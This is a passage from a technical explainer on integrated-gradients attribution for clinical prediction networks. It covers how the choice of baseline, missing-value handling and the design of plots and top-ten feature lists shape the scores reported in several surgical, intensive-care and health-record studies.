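For image classifiers, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output for the baseline is near zero, so that the scores can be read as a property of the input alone. A health record has no obvious counterpart to a black image, since every patient has an age and a heart rate.

Shickel and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. Because they had standardised their data to a mean of zero, they interpret this baseline as the average value of each variable in the cohort. The scores therefore show how a patient differs from other people having surgery at a university hospital, rather than from a healthy person. Many of these surgical patients were already ill. In the development data, the median age was 59 and the median Charlson index, a score for chronic illness, was 4.

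With this baseline, a feature scores zero when its value is average. A patient with average creatinine and a heart rate one standard deviation above average, (0, 1), has a logit of −2.5. This is 0.5 above the baseline's logit, and heart rate receives the whole 0.5. For this patient, the average slope is 1.4 for creatinine and 0.5 for heart rate, so the model is nearly three times as sensitive to creatinine. Creatinine scores zero only because its distance from the baseline is zero. A doctor may find a normal creatinine reassuring, but it gets no credit with this baseline for keeping the risk low.

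*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the same effect in images, where dark objects mostly fail to show up in the attribution map if the baseline is black. Using random noise as the baseline avoids this, but the network was not trained on such noise either.

A different baseline can reverse the order of the features. With the average patient as the baseline, the original patient, whose creatinine is 2 and heart rate is 1, scored 2.8 for creatinine and 1.3 for heart rate. The new baseline is a person with almost the same creatinine, 1.8, but a slow heart rate, −1. Along the line between them, the slope for creatinine averages 1.0 over a distance of 0.2, so creatinine scores 0.2. The slope for heart rate averages 2.02 over a distance of 2, so heart rate scores 4.04.

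Both results are correct. One explains why this patient's risk is higher than an average patient's, and the other explains why it is higher than that of someone with equally poor kidney function and a slow heart rate. Checking that the baseline output is low doesn't help choose between them, because the model gives the two reference patients nearly the same risk, 4.7% and 4.1%.

### Zeros in a health record

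The description "average patient" fits a standardised laboratory value. It fits several other kinds of input badly.

In the Florida network, a surgeon embedding of 64 zeros doesn't represent the average surgeon or any actual surgeon. Software can also implement a zero baseline differently, by setting the category number to zero instead of the embedding. Shickel and colleagues number the categories from 0 upwards, so this would compare every patient with whichever surgeon is number 0.

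Sundararajan and colleagues accept all-zero embeddings as a baseline for text, although they correspond to no valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. This argument is weaker for hospital data. A surgeon's embedding may be small because she performed few operations in the training data, regardless of how her patients fare. Also, many laboratory values lie close to their average and score little, while a category's embedding is rarely close to all zeros. This difference may be one reason why embedded variables take so many places in the published surgical lists.

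Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, propose the mean embedding as a baseline for sequences of medical codes. It doesn't correspond to a real code, but it keeps the points on the line between baseline and input closer to typical records. They tested it on one dataset for new heart failure and another for early death. On both, removing the highest-scoring codes changed the prediction more with the mean embedding than with their original baseline, and keeping only those codes preserved the prediction better.

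The same study adjusts how quickly $\alpha$ moves along the line, choosing the pace for each patient that concentrates the scores on the fewest codes. A measure of how widely the scores were spread across codes fell by 9–18% as a result. The exact integral doesn't depend on the pace, so any such effect must come from how the software spaces or weights its steps. A shorter explanation obtained this way is easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the network uses fewer codes.

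Missing values cause a different problem. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline has to be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a real measurement that equals the baseline from a placeholder for a missing one. In the Florida data, missing creatinine values are replaced with the median, which is probably a little below the mean used as the baseline, because a few patients have very high values. Since the filled-in value is close to the baseline, its score will usually be near zero.

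The missingness indicator may carry the effect instead. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to the logit whenever someone measured creatinine, because doctors test the patients they worry about, and that the indicator is 1 for a measured value and 0 for a filled-in one. For a patient without a test, the indicator's score depends on the baseline:

- If the baseline indicator is 1, the score is −0.6, because the patient is being compared with someone who had the test.
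- If it is 0, the score is 0, and the missing test has no visible effect.
- If it is 0.8, the average in a hospital that tests 80% of its patients, the score is −0.48.

Shickel and colleagues say in one place that they standardised all continuous inputs and in another that they standardised all variables. If they left the indicators of whether each test was done as 0 and 1, their zero baseline is a patient for whom nobody measured anything, and every test that a real patient had would get a score for having been done. If they standardised the indicators too, the baseline is a patient for whom each test was partly done. In both cases, the baseline is not quite the average patient that their description suggests.

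An average baseline is also odd for inputs that involve time. The network represents the day of admission by two numbers that place the seven days on a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. Setting both numbers to their averages gives a point near the centre of the circle, which does not correspond to any day. IG needs the baseline to have the same shape as the input, so the baseline signals from the operating room must cover as many minutes as the patient's operation. For a patient who spent nine hours in surgery, the baseline therefore contains nine hours of flat, average signals, but its separate input for the duration of surgery is set to the average, which is much shorter.

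The points between the baseline and the patient may be just as unrealistic, since they contain partial diagnoses and fractions of a surgeon's embedding. IG gives the slope at each of these points full weight, even though the network was trained on no records like them.

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how developers scale the data. Contreras and colleagues rescaled each variable so that the lowest value in the development data became 0 and the highest became 1. They computed IG at the embedding layers, and their description of the method doesn't name a baseline. If a developer applied a zero baseline directly to data scaled this way, the reference patient would have the lowest recorded age, sodium and blood pressure, and the lowest coma score, which means deep unconsciousness. A real patient with that coma score would match the baseline on this variable, so IG would give the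 score no credit for her high risk.

### What each kind of baseline compares

The table shows the kidney-injury scores for the same patient, with a creatinine of 2 and a heart rate of 1, against six baselines. When a baseline uses two sampled patients, the logit is the average of their logits.

| Baseline (creatinine, heart rate) | Baseline's logit | Creatinine's score | Heart rate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
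| Average patient (0, 0) | −3.00 | 2.80 | 1.30 |
| Similar creatinine, slow heart (1.8, −1) | −3.14 | 0.20 | 4.04 |
| Two sampled patients (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −1.85 | 2.30 | 0.65 |
| Healthy reference (−0.5, −0.5) | −3.55 | 3.00 | 1.65 |
| Counterfactual with lower creatinine (0, 1) | −2.50 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Counterfactual with slower heart (2, −0.71) | −2.50 | 0 | 3.60 |

Experiments on real tabular data also show that the choice of baseline matters. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common baselines across several datasets and four attribution methods. Some baselines rarely produced scores that distinguished between features, and the study recommends considering the data's distribution when choosing a baseline.

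Erion and colleagues introduced expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) because developers often pick a single baseline arbitrarily. The method averages over baseline patients drawn from a dataset to represent that a feature's value is unknown. If the logit is a weighted sum of the features, the result is the same as using the average patient as the baseline, so sampling matters only when the model has curved effects or interactions.

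Averaging the scores over several sampled baseline patients can fix the problem with using average values as the baseline. Take the patient at (0, 1) and two sampled patients at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is (0, 0). Against the average patient, creatinine scored 0 and heart rate 0.5. Against the two sampled patients, creatinine scores −0.4 and heart rate 0.1, so the normal creatinine now counts as lowering the risk. The total also differs, because the average of the two patients' logits is −2.2, while the logit of the average patient is −3.

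A developer who samples baselines must still decide whom to sample. If the reference group is everyone who had surgery, the planned procedure may score highly, because some operations are much riskier than others. If the group includes only people having the same operation, the procedure scores exactly zero and the other features account for the whole difference in output. A surgeon who knows which operation she will perform may learn more from the second comparison. In the Florida data, operations also vary in length, so a developer would have to cut or stretch the sampled series to match the patient's.

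Getnet and colleagues use a resting recording as the baseline for a network that infers physical exertion from electrocardiograms. They reject the all-zero baseline that Yu and colleagues used for electrocardiograms, because no physiological condition produces an all-zero recording and cardiologists look for departures from a normal trace. The resting recording and the patient's recording may start at different points in the heartbeat, which would create large differences unrelated to exertion. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting trace by up to one heartbeat and keep the position that best matches the patient's trace.

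A baseline for surgical patients is harder to define. A healthy 30-year-old is a poor comparison for an 80-year-old with heart disease, because age and chronic illness would dominate the attribution scores and hide anything a surgeon could still act on.

A **counterfactual baseline** is an altered version of the patient's own record for which the model predicts a low risk. *IG2* (2024) requires the baseline to receive the desired prediction, look realistic and resemble the patient whose prediction is being explained. Sampled patients fail the last requirement because a developer draws them without regard to that patient.

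The last two rows of the table show that the ranking depends on which counterfactual the developer picks. Lowering either creatinine by 2 standard deviations or heart rate by about 1.7 brings the logit to −2.5, and whichever feature changes receives the entire score. A program that looked for the smallest change to a single feature would choose heart rate and rank it first, although creatinine ranks first when the baseline is the average patient.

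Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can reduce a network's score for an object to zero. If the changed image is the baseline, the attributions contain artefacts of that change. A search for the nearest low-risk record could find a similar quirk in a clinical model. Each patient also has a different counterfactual, so a ranking that combines many patients mixes different comparisons.

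*Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients* (Duell and Seisenberger, 2023) applied a counterfactual baseline to medical records. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, a paper on medical images, that the earlier work did not compare the counterfactual with other baselines or formally assess the quality of the scores. The earlier work therefore shows that the method can be applied to tabular records, but not that a counterfactual is a better baseline than the average patient.

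### Semantic missingness in medical images

For images, Geiger and colleagues propose a baseline that shows the same patient without the disease. It must give a near-zero output for the disease, be a plausible image, and be close to the patient's own image. They call this standard semantic missingness. The usual definition, which they call basic missingness, requires only the near-zero output.

The motivating case is manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing. Some swallowing disorders appear as an absence of pressure. A baseline of zeros has the same value as the diseased area, so the difference between input and baseline in the IG formula is zero there, and the area receives zero attribution.

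To make the counterfactuals, Geiger and colleagues trained two image generators. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and converts the code back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class, without using the classifier. Geiger and colleagues tested the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays of patients with air around a lung, and 277 brain MRI scans with tumours. All the images came with outlines of the diseased area.

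Their most direct measure is the share of the total attribution that falls outside the outline, where lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Expected gradients, 50 normal images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Average normal image | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
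| Method of Duell and Seisenberger | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual from the VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual from the diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactual baseline did best on every dataset, though on the X-rays its lead over a blurred copy was small. Two other measures of overlap with the outline gave similar results. The area under the precision-recall curve is higher when the top-scoring pixels lie inside the outline. On manometry, it rose from 0.19 with a baseline of zeros to 0.32 with the VAE's counterfactual, and on brain MRI it rose from 0.39 to 0.45. The mean squared error between the attribution map and the outline fell from 0.045 to 0.042 on manometry and changed less on brain MRI.

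Even the best baseline left at least 60% of the attribution outside the diseased area. The ranking of the ordinary baselines also varied by dataset. On brain MRI, zeros did better than expected gradients, probably because the tumours in these scans are mostly bright, so black reasonably represents their absence. An average of normal images, the nearest equivalent to the Florida baseline, was slightly better than zeros on manometry and much worse on brain MRI.

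Geiger and colleagues also prove that a perfect counterfactual, identical to the patient except where the disease is, puts all the attribution on the diseased area. This follows from the IG formula, which gives zero attribution to any pixel that is the same in both images. A counterfactual can therefore hide a model's faults. Suppose a classifier recognised a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the generator restored the lung but left the drain in place, the drain would score zero and the attribution map would look medically sensible.

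Overlap with a doctor's outline therefore tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell. As a control, they took the map from the zero baseline and erased every score outside the outline. If the classifier relied on the outlined area and the test worked, this map should have produced a steep fall, but it did not on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier uses information from elsewhere in the image, or replacing pixels disturbs it for unrelated reasons. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

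The realism of the counterfactuals varied too. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each group of images was from real healthy ones. For brain MRI, the distance was 1,240 for diseased images and 291 for the VAE's counterfactuals. For chest X-rays, the two kinds of counterfactual were only slightly closer to healthy images than the diseased images were, with distances of 388 and 348 compared with 414.

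These results concern images. For health records, a generator would have to produce a plausible low-risk version of a patient with hundreds of linked laboratory values, codes and missingness indicators, and there is no equivalent of an object's outline to check the scores against. The criticism of all-zero baselines also applies to health records, because a dangerous value can equal the baseline just as an important pixel can.

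### What to report

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for papers that publish attribution scores. In their scheme, an IG score depends on a reference and a path. The path is a straight line unless otherwise stated, but the reference has no default.

A paper on a clinical network should state what the baseline contains for each kind of input, including measurements, missingness indicators, categories and time series, and whether the developer set it before or after scaling and embedding. Describing the baseline only as "zero" leaves out these details. If the baselines are sampled, the paper should say how many there are and which group of patients they came from. If they are counterfactuals, it should state which features the search was allowed to change.

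A paper should specify the output just as carefully, stating which head it explains, at what point in the patient's care, on the logit or the probability scale, and with what weights if the developer combined several heads. It should also report the model's output for the baseline. Shickel and colleagues name their baseline and explain how they interpret it, which is more than Contreras and colleagues do, but a reader would still have to guess how the baseline treats surgeons and missing tests.

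Most of this fits in a caption. For the patient in the two-feature example, the caption could read, "The scores add up to the difference between this patient's kidney-injury logit (1.1) and that of a patient with average creatinine and heart rate (−3.0)." For the Florida network, the caption would need another sentence, such as, "The reference patient has every test marked as measured, the mean embedding for each category, and average vital signs throughout an operation of the same length."

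## Reading one patient's attribution plot

Developers plot one patient's attribution scores in three main ways. All three show the scores relative to the baseline, in the units of the output being explained, such as logits.

| Plot | What one mark stands for | Size of the score | Sign of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar or waterfall chart | One feature | Length of the bar | Direction, often with a colour |
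| Heat map over time | One signal at one moment | Depth of colour | Hue, if the plot uses two |
| Highlighted record | One code or test | Depth of colour | Hue, if the plot uses two |

### Bar and waterfall charts

In a bar chart, each feature's bar starts at zero. Features with bars on one side raised the output relative to the baseline, and those with bars on the other side lowered it. A waterfall chart lays the same bars end to end, so the first starts at the baseline's output and the last ends at the patient's.

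For the patient in the two-feature example, whose creatinine is 2 and heart rate is 1, the chart has these steps:

| Step | Change in logit | Running total | Total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Creatinine | +2.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Heart rate | +1.3 | 1.1 | 75% |

Creatinine accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in logits. In the last column, creatinine seems to add 40 percentage points and heart rate 30, but those figures depend on the order of the bars. With heart rate first, the running total goes from 4.7% to 15% and then to 75%, so heart rate seems to add 11 points and creatinine 60. A developer who wants bars in percentage points should run IG on the probability itself, which gives creatinine 47 points and heart rate 23 in either order.

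The running total also isn't a prediction for any patient. For a patient with this creatinine and an average heart rate, the model gives a logit of −1, or a probability of 27%. The running total of −0.2 is 0.8 higher because it includes creatinine's half of the interaction.

Long bars can also cancel each other out. If the patient's heart rate were −1 instead of 1, the chart would show +1.2 for creatinine and −1.3 for heart rate, but her logit would be −3.1, almost the same as the average patient's.

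When a network has hundreds of inputs, a waterfall chart of a patient's ten largest scores needs one more bar for the sum of the remaining features' scores. Without it, the bars usually end above or below the patient's output.

Some attribution plots show the size of each score but not its sign. In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from 1,519 ambulance transfers of critically ill children in London to train two networks. One predicts respiratory deterioration in the next 15 minutes, and the other predicts cardiovascular deterioration. Each network receives vital signs once a second, and a signal's score can be positive at one moment and negative at the next. If heart rate adds 0.3 to the output in one minute and subtracts 0.3 in the next, its scores sum to zero. Kapur and colleagues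 therefore took absolute values, which would give heart rate a total of 0.6 in this example.

Absolute values keep an active feature from disappearing, but the bars no longer add up to the change in output or show whether a feature raised or lowered it. Kapur and colleagues present two such charts from the same transfer. The respiratory network predicted a 91% chance of deterioration, which did occur, and the cardiovascular network predicted 18%, with no event. Blood pressure ranks first in both charts, and they describe it as driving the high risk in the first and as reassuring in the second. The bars can't support either description, because blood pressure could have lowered the predicted risk in the first case and raised it in the second.

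### Heat maps of an operation and an intensive-care stay

A heat map over time usually has one row per signal, with time running from left to right. Some developers instead draw each signal as a line and shade it where the scores are large. A numbered colour scale shows which score each shade represents. Without one, a reader can only compare shades within the plot.

Shickel and colleagues published a time plot for a patient who needed more than 48 hours of ventilation after surgery. Each row shows one signal from the operating room, with its name on the left and its range of values on the right. According to the caption, IG highlighted rapid increases in heart rate and exhaled carbon dioxide, fluctuations in the pressure in the breathing circuit, and changes in blood oxygen.

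However, IG scores each minute's value separately, so it has no score for a rapid increase. The person looking at the plot recognises the rise. A network that used only the average heart rate over the whole operation would also produce dark minutes after the rise, because those values are furthest from the baseline. To find out whether the speed of the rise matters, a developer would have to run the network on a slower rise with the same average.

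The caption also calls these patterns important for the "updated risk prediction", which includes data from the operation. With a baseline of zeros, the scores explain why the patient's risk differs from an average patient's, but a reader could think they explain why it changed during surgery. Keeping the patient's own preoperative data in the baseline and replacing only the operating-room signals with averages would come closer to explaining that change.

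Contreras and colleagues used orange shading on six vital signs to explain the predictions of APRICOT-M, their intensive-care network. One example is a patient who went on a ventilator about 136 hours after admission, received drugs to raise blood pressure about eight hours later, and died at about 280 hours. The predicted risk of death began to climb around 200 hours. Darker orange means a higher attribution, but the plot uses only one hue, so it is unclear how it treats readings that lowered the risk. The figure also plots both the risk of instability and the risk of death, and readers can't tell from the caption which risk the shading explains.

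The time axis is also easy to misread. APRICOT-M makes a separate prediction for each four-hour window, so a 280-hour stay has about 70 predictions, each with its own set of scores. The readings behind a dark patch at hour 150 can't have contributed to the predicted risk of death at hour 200, because the network no longer received them by then. Shades at distant times are comparable only if the developer used the same colour scale for every prediction.

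### Why it is hard to find the minute that mattered

A patient's heart rate usually changes little from one minute to the next, so a network can get almost the same information from either minute. Suppose the heart rate stays one standard deviation above average for ten minutes. One network adds half of the ten-minute average to the logit, and IG gives each minute 0.05. Another adds half of the final minute's value, and IG gives that minute 0.5 and the others nothing. Both networks predict the same risk for this patient, but the first plot is uniformly pale and the second has one dark minute. Each plot is correct for its network, but neither shows that the final minute was medically more important than the others.

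Pale colours can also add up to a large effect. A signal that scores 0.01 every minute contributes 1.8 to the logit over a three-hour operation. A single laboratory value with a score of 0.5 would be fifty times darker on the same colour scale but contribute less than a third as much.

Recurrent networks make it even harder to identify the minute that mattered. The Florida network processes the operation forwards and backwards, so its internal summary for minute 60 also contains information from earlier and later minutes. When an attention component gives minute 60 a high weight, the important reading may have come from another time. IG avoids this error by following the slopes back to the readings, but it can still spread the attribution across readings from several minutes.

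For example, suppose a network adds 1 to the logit if a patient has at least one minute of low blood pressure, no matter how many. If a patient has five such minutes, IG gives each of them 0.2, yet erasing any one of them would leave the logit unchanged. A network that adds 0.2 for every low minute would produce the same map for this patient. Similarly, if low blood pressure is dangerous only when a fast heart rate follows half an hour later, IG divides the credit between the two moments, but the map doesn't show that the danger depends on their combination.

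Some of the values on the map are also estimates. Shickel and colleagues filled the gaps in each signal with straight lines between readings. If the systolic pressure was 120 at minute 0 and 80 at minute 5, with no reading in between, the network receives 112, 104, 96 and 88 for the missing minutes. IG scores those values too, so the map can darken steadily over four minutes when nobody measured the pressure. A reader who sees only the pressure row can't tell which values were filled in.

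A developer can mark the filled-in minutes on the plot, or treat the interpolation as the first layer of the network and compute scores only for the real measurements. The second option works because each filled-in value is a weighted average of the readings on either side. APRICOT-M avoids the problem by accepting irregular records without filling gaps. Kapur and colleagues repeated each cuff reading of blood pressure every second until the next one. If the cuff inflates every five minutes, one reading becomes 300 inputs, and its contribution is the signed sum of all 300 scores.

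### When attribution spikes match the vital signs

Kapur and colleagues compared the timing of changes in attribution scores and vital signs. In a two-year-old patient, the scores for higher risk, drawn in red, rose when blood oxygen saturation fell below 94%. They rose again each of the three times that blood pressure went above the 95th centile for the child's age. Kapur and colleagues conclude that the model's internal logic is well synchronised with established paediatric thresholds. They call the comparison a correlation analysis, but they report no correlation coefficient, and their evidence is the plots from this one child.

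An attribution spike when a child's oxygen falls makes the explanation plausible, since a doctor would also worry at that point. But it is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to how the network works. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by the input's distance from its baseline, so any signal the network uses at all will tend to produce a spike when it moves far from its baseline value.

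The scaling of the oxygen signal shows how this happens. Kapur and colleagues subtract 97 from the saturation and divide by 6, so a reading of 97% becomes 0, 94% becomes −0.5 and 85% becomes −2. They don't name their baseline, but suppose it is 0 and the network adds 0.4 to the logit for each unit that the scaled signal falls. The three readings then have attributions of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Attribution rises steadily as saturation falls, although this network has no threshold at 94% or anywhere else.

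The match would look just as good if the network hardly used oxygen saturation. If the effect were 0.004 per unit instead of 0.4, the scores would be a hundred times smaller, but the curve would have the same shape. A plot that stretches each curve to fill its panel would hide the difference. In the chart for the 91% prediction, Kapur and colleagues list oxygen saturation after both kinds of blood pressure, earlier cardiovascular events, exhaled carbon dioxide and respiratory rate. A test of faithfulness would have to change the oxygen readings and measure how the prediction changes.

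### Highlighted codes in a patient's record

A highlighted record shows the patient's codes as text, with each code coloured by its score. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) use this format for BERT-LER in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*. BERT-LER is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it processes medical events much as those models process words. Each diagnosis, prescription, procedure or laboratory test is one token, and the network accepts up to 512 tokens from at most five years of a patient's history. Du and colleagues trained it on about half of a database of 75 million patients, then adapted it to particular predictions.

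Their example is a hypothetical 40-year-old woman with asthma. The network gives her a 60% probability of losing control of the disease in the following year. Tokens that pushed the prediction towards loss of control are green, and darker green means a stronger push. Kapur and colleagues instead use red for higher risk.

Du and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of patients who did and did not lose control, but only 40% of the test patients lost control. If the network is otherwise well calibrated, a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to a real risk of about 50%.

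Each token enters the network as an embedding of 768 numbers. IG gives each number a score, and Du and colleagues add these up to get one score per token, which determines its shade. With an embedding of only three numbers, for example, a token with scores of +0.30, −0.25 and +0.05 would get the same shade as one with +0.04, +0.03 and +0.03, because both sum to 0.10. The sum is still the token's correct share of the output, but a pale token can contain large effects that cancel.

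Du and colleagues describe the baseline in two ways. Their main text gives an all-zero embedding for every token. An appendix keeps zeros for diagnoses and drugs but uses other references elsewhere, so shades on the same page can answer different questions:

- A prescription for prednisone, a steroid, is compared with zeros, which stand for the absence of a token.
- The token for female sex is compared with the average of the embeddings for "male", "female" and "unknown". Du and colleagues chose this because demographic tokens always appear at the start of the record, and a zero baseline inflated their scores.
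- A laboratory result is compared with a result in the middle of the range.

A laboratory token combines two embeddings, one for the test and one for the result. The result is recorded as one of ten percentile groups, calculated from the whole database. The highlighted record labels results "LOW" (the bottom 30%), "MODERATE" (the middle 40%) or "HIGH" (the top 30%). The example patient's haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, is labelled "LOW". This means that it falls in the bottom 30% of results in the database, which doesn't necessarily make her anaemic. Women normally have a lower haematocrit than men, so a healthy woman could easily receive this label.

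The shade of a laboratory token shows a single attribution for the test and its result together. The patient also has a low arterial pH, which doctors mostly measure in people who are seriously ill, so the request may be as informative as the number. Du and colleagues trained a version of BERT-LER without the results, using only which tests were done and when. For loss of asthma control, AUROC fell only from 0.682 to 0.676. For predicting a low sodium result, it fell from 0.867 to 0.698. For asthma, then, a reader has little reason to assume that a dark laboratory token reflects the result.

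The format also can't show missing information. A test that nobody ordered produces no token to highlight, even if its absence lowers the network's risk estimate. One drug can also appear under several codes, and several pale tokens for it may together outweigh one dark diagnosis. Albuterol, an inhaler that relieves asthma symptoms, has multiple codes for its different formulations and packages, and Du and colleagues advise interpreting their scores together.

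Du and colleagues judged the explanations by comparing them with medical knowledge and with the top features of other models. They say they have not formally tested faithfulness or stability.

### Common misreadings

In charts that use red for higher risk, a normal value can have a red bar. For example, a patient whose creatinine and heart rate are exactly average might be compared with a healthy reference half a standard deviation lower on both. Her creatinine scores 0.4 and her heart rate 0.15, so both bars are red, though neither value would worry a doctor. Conversely, the unusually slow heart rate in the earlier example had a negative score. To tell whether a value is abnormal, a reader needs the laboratory's reference range or a doctor's judgement.

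A feature can have a short bar even if it strongly affects the network's output. Suppose very low and very high sodium each add 1 to the logit compared with a normal value, and sodium doesn't interact with other features. If the baseline patient has very low sodium and the patient has very high sodium, sodium's score is zero. Running the network again with the patient's sodium set to normal would reveal the effect, because the logit would fall by 1.

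A long bar also does not show that changing the feature would help the patient. Albuterol inhalers are among the strongest predictors of worsening asthma in BERT-LER because people whose asthma is poorly controlled use them more. Taking the inhaler away would remove the token and probably lower the predicted risk, but it would leave the patient without relief.

The plotting software sets the order of features in a waterfall chart, usually by size, and reversing it would not change any score. A chart that lists creatinine before heart rate therefore does not show that the network used them in that order. Similarly, a heat map follows the order of events in the patient's care, not the order of the network's calculations.

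## Building a top-ten list and checking how firm its order is

To turn thousands of per-patient explanations into one top-ten list, a developer has to reduce each feature's scores to a single number. Several reasonable rules for doing this give different lists. Even with a fixed rule, the order can change when the developer retrains the same network.

### Four rules, four orders

Suppose a developer runs integrated gradients on four patients and gets these scores for three features:

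| Feature | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.6 |

Feature A could be a vital sign that raises predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others. Feature B adds the same amount for everyone. Feature C could be a rare diagnosis that only the fourth patient has.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
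|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the signed scores | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | C, B, A |
| Mean absolute score | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A, C, B |
| Mean absolute score where the feature is present | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 | C, A, B |
| Median absolute score | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 | A, B, C |

The signed mean measures how far a feature shifts the group's average output from the baseline's, so A's effects cancel. The mean absolute score measures how far a feature moves an output in either direction. Averaging only over patients who have the feature shows how much it matters when present, but here it ranks C first based on one patient. The median describes a typical patient, and C has no effect on it.

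The signed mean works especially badly when the baseline is the average patient. If a standardised feature $z$ adds $wz$ to the logit, its score for each patient is $wz$. These scores average to $w$ times the mean of $z$, which is zero, so the feature ranks last however large $w$ is. Only features with curved effects, interactions or a different kind of baseline can rank high.

Before combining scores across patients, the developer also has to combine the scores of all the inputs that belong to one feature, such as the 64 numbers in a surgeon's embedding or the heart rate at every minute of an operation. If half of the 64 numbers have a score of +0.01 and half have a score of −0.01, the signed scores add up to 0, while their absolute values add up to 0.64. Adding absolute values therefore favours features that enter the network as many numbers.

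### Rules in published studies

In their study of ambulance transfers, Kapur and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores so that a signal's positive and negative scores would not cancel. Medical codes and terms pose another difficulty because some occur in nearly every record and others in very few.

Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, trained networks to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The inputs included medical terms that software had extracted from clinical notes. For each term, they added up the signed IG scores over all the numbers in its embedding, all time steps and all hospital stays, then multiplied the sum by a factor that is larger for rarer terms:

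$$\text{importance} = \Big(\sum \text{IG}\Big) \times \log\frac{N}{d}$$

$N$ is the number of stays in the sample (5,000), and $d$ is the number of stays in which the term appears. "Nothing by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure" were among the most important terms.

Importance still depends on a term's frequency after the factor is applied. If a term contributes the same amount, $s$, to each of the $d$ stays in which it appears, the sum is $ds$ and the importance is $ds\log(N/d)$. With the natural logarithm, this is $230s$ for a term in 50 stays, $1{,}839s$ for a term in 1,839 stays and $474s$ for a term in 4,500 stays. The rule therefore favours terms found in roughly a third of stays. A term in 50 stays would need to contribute eight times as much per stay to match them, and a term in every stay would score zero.

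Long stays also count for more, because the sum runs over time steps and the network receives earlier terms again at later steps. A term that adds 0.01 at each of 100 steps contributes as much as one that adds 1.0 once. Kotula and colleagues used a balanced patient sample, but fewer than 5% of the hospital's patients deteriorated, so the list doesn't describe an ordinary ward population.

They also ran the analysis on the simplest of their networks that used notes. Its area under the precision-recall curve, their main performance measure, was 0.158, compared with 0.199 for a network without notes and 0.208 for the best network. A hospital would therefore have little reason to deploy the network used to produce this list.

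In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) ranked codes by how often they scored highly instead of adding up their scores. Their network predicts pancreatic cancer from the diagnoses and prescriptions of US veterans. They counted how often each code was among the highest-scoring 10% in a record, then adjusted for how often the code occurred at all. High blood pressure came first among the diagnoses, and lisinopril, a drug that treats it, came first among the medications.

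This rule prevents a few very large scores from dominating the list, but it discards the size of every score. A code that barely enters the top tenth counts as much as one with ten times its score. Every record also has a top tenth, even if all its scores are tiny. This matters because Zheng and colleagues describe applying the rule to the 1,000 highest-risk and the 1,000 lowest-risk histories in their training data, although the caption of their table mentions only high-risk patients.

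They chose these extremes because they expected moderate predictions to have uninformative scores. They write that for high-risk patients who did develop cancer, "we would expect the attributions to look reasonable". We may learn little from such a list about patients near a screening threshold, for whom the prediction could change a decision.

The list also doesn't give the sign of each feature's attribution. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is fifth, and Zheng and colleagues say earlier research has associated it with a lower risk of pancreatic cancer. A reader can't tell from the list whether metformin usually raised or lowered the network's output.

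### The surgical network's nine lists

Shickel and colleagues publish ten features and their scores for each complication. The table below gives the first three and the last from each list.

| Complication | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long intensive-care stay | Peak inspiratory pressure, 0.068 | Heart rate, 0.063 | Blood oxygen, 0.062 | Surgery type, 0.023 |
| Long ventilation | Inspired oxygen, 0.067 | Peak inspiratory pressure, 0.053 | Heart rate, 0.053 | ZIP code, 0.022 |
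| Wound | Primary procedure, 0.066 | Surgeon specialty, 0.043 | Attending surgeon, 0.037 | Mean platelet volume, 0.021 |
| Neurological | Primary procedure, 0.037 | Surgery type, 0.035 | Blood oxygen, 0.034 | Systolic pressure, 0.024 |
| Cardiovascular | Systolic pressure, 0.068 | Peak inspiratory pressure, 0.064 | Blood oxygen, 0.061 | Surgery duration, 0.020 |
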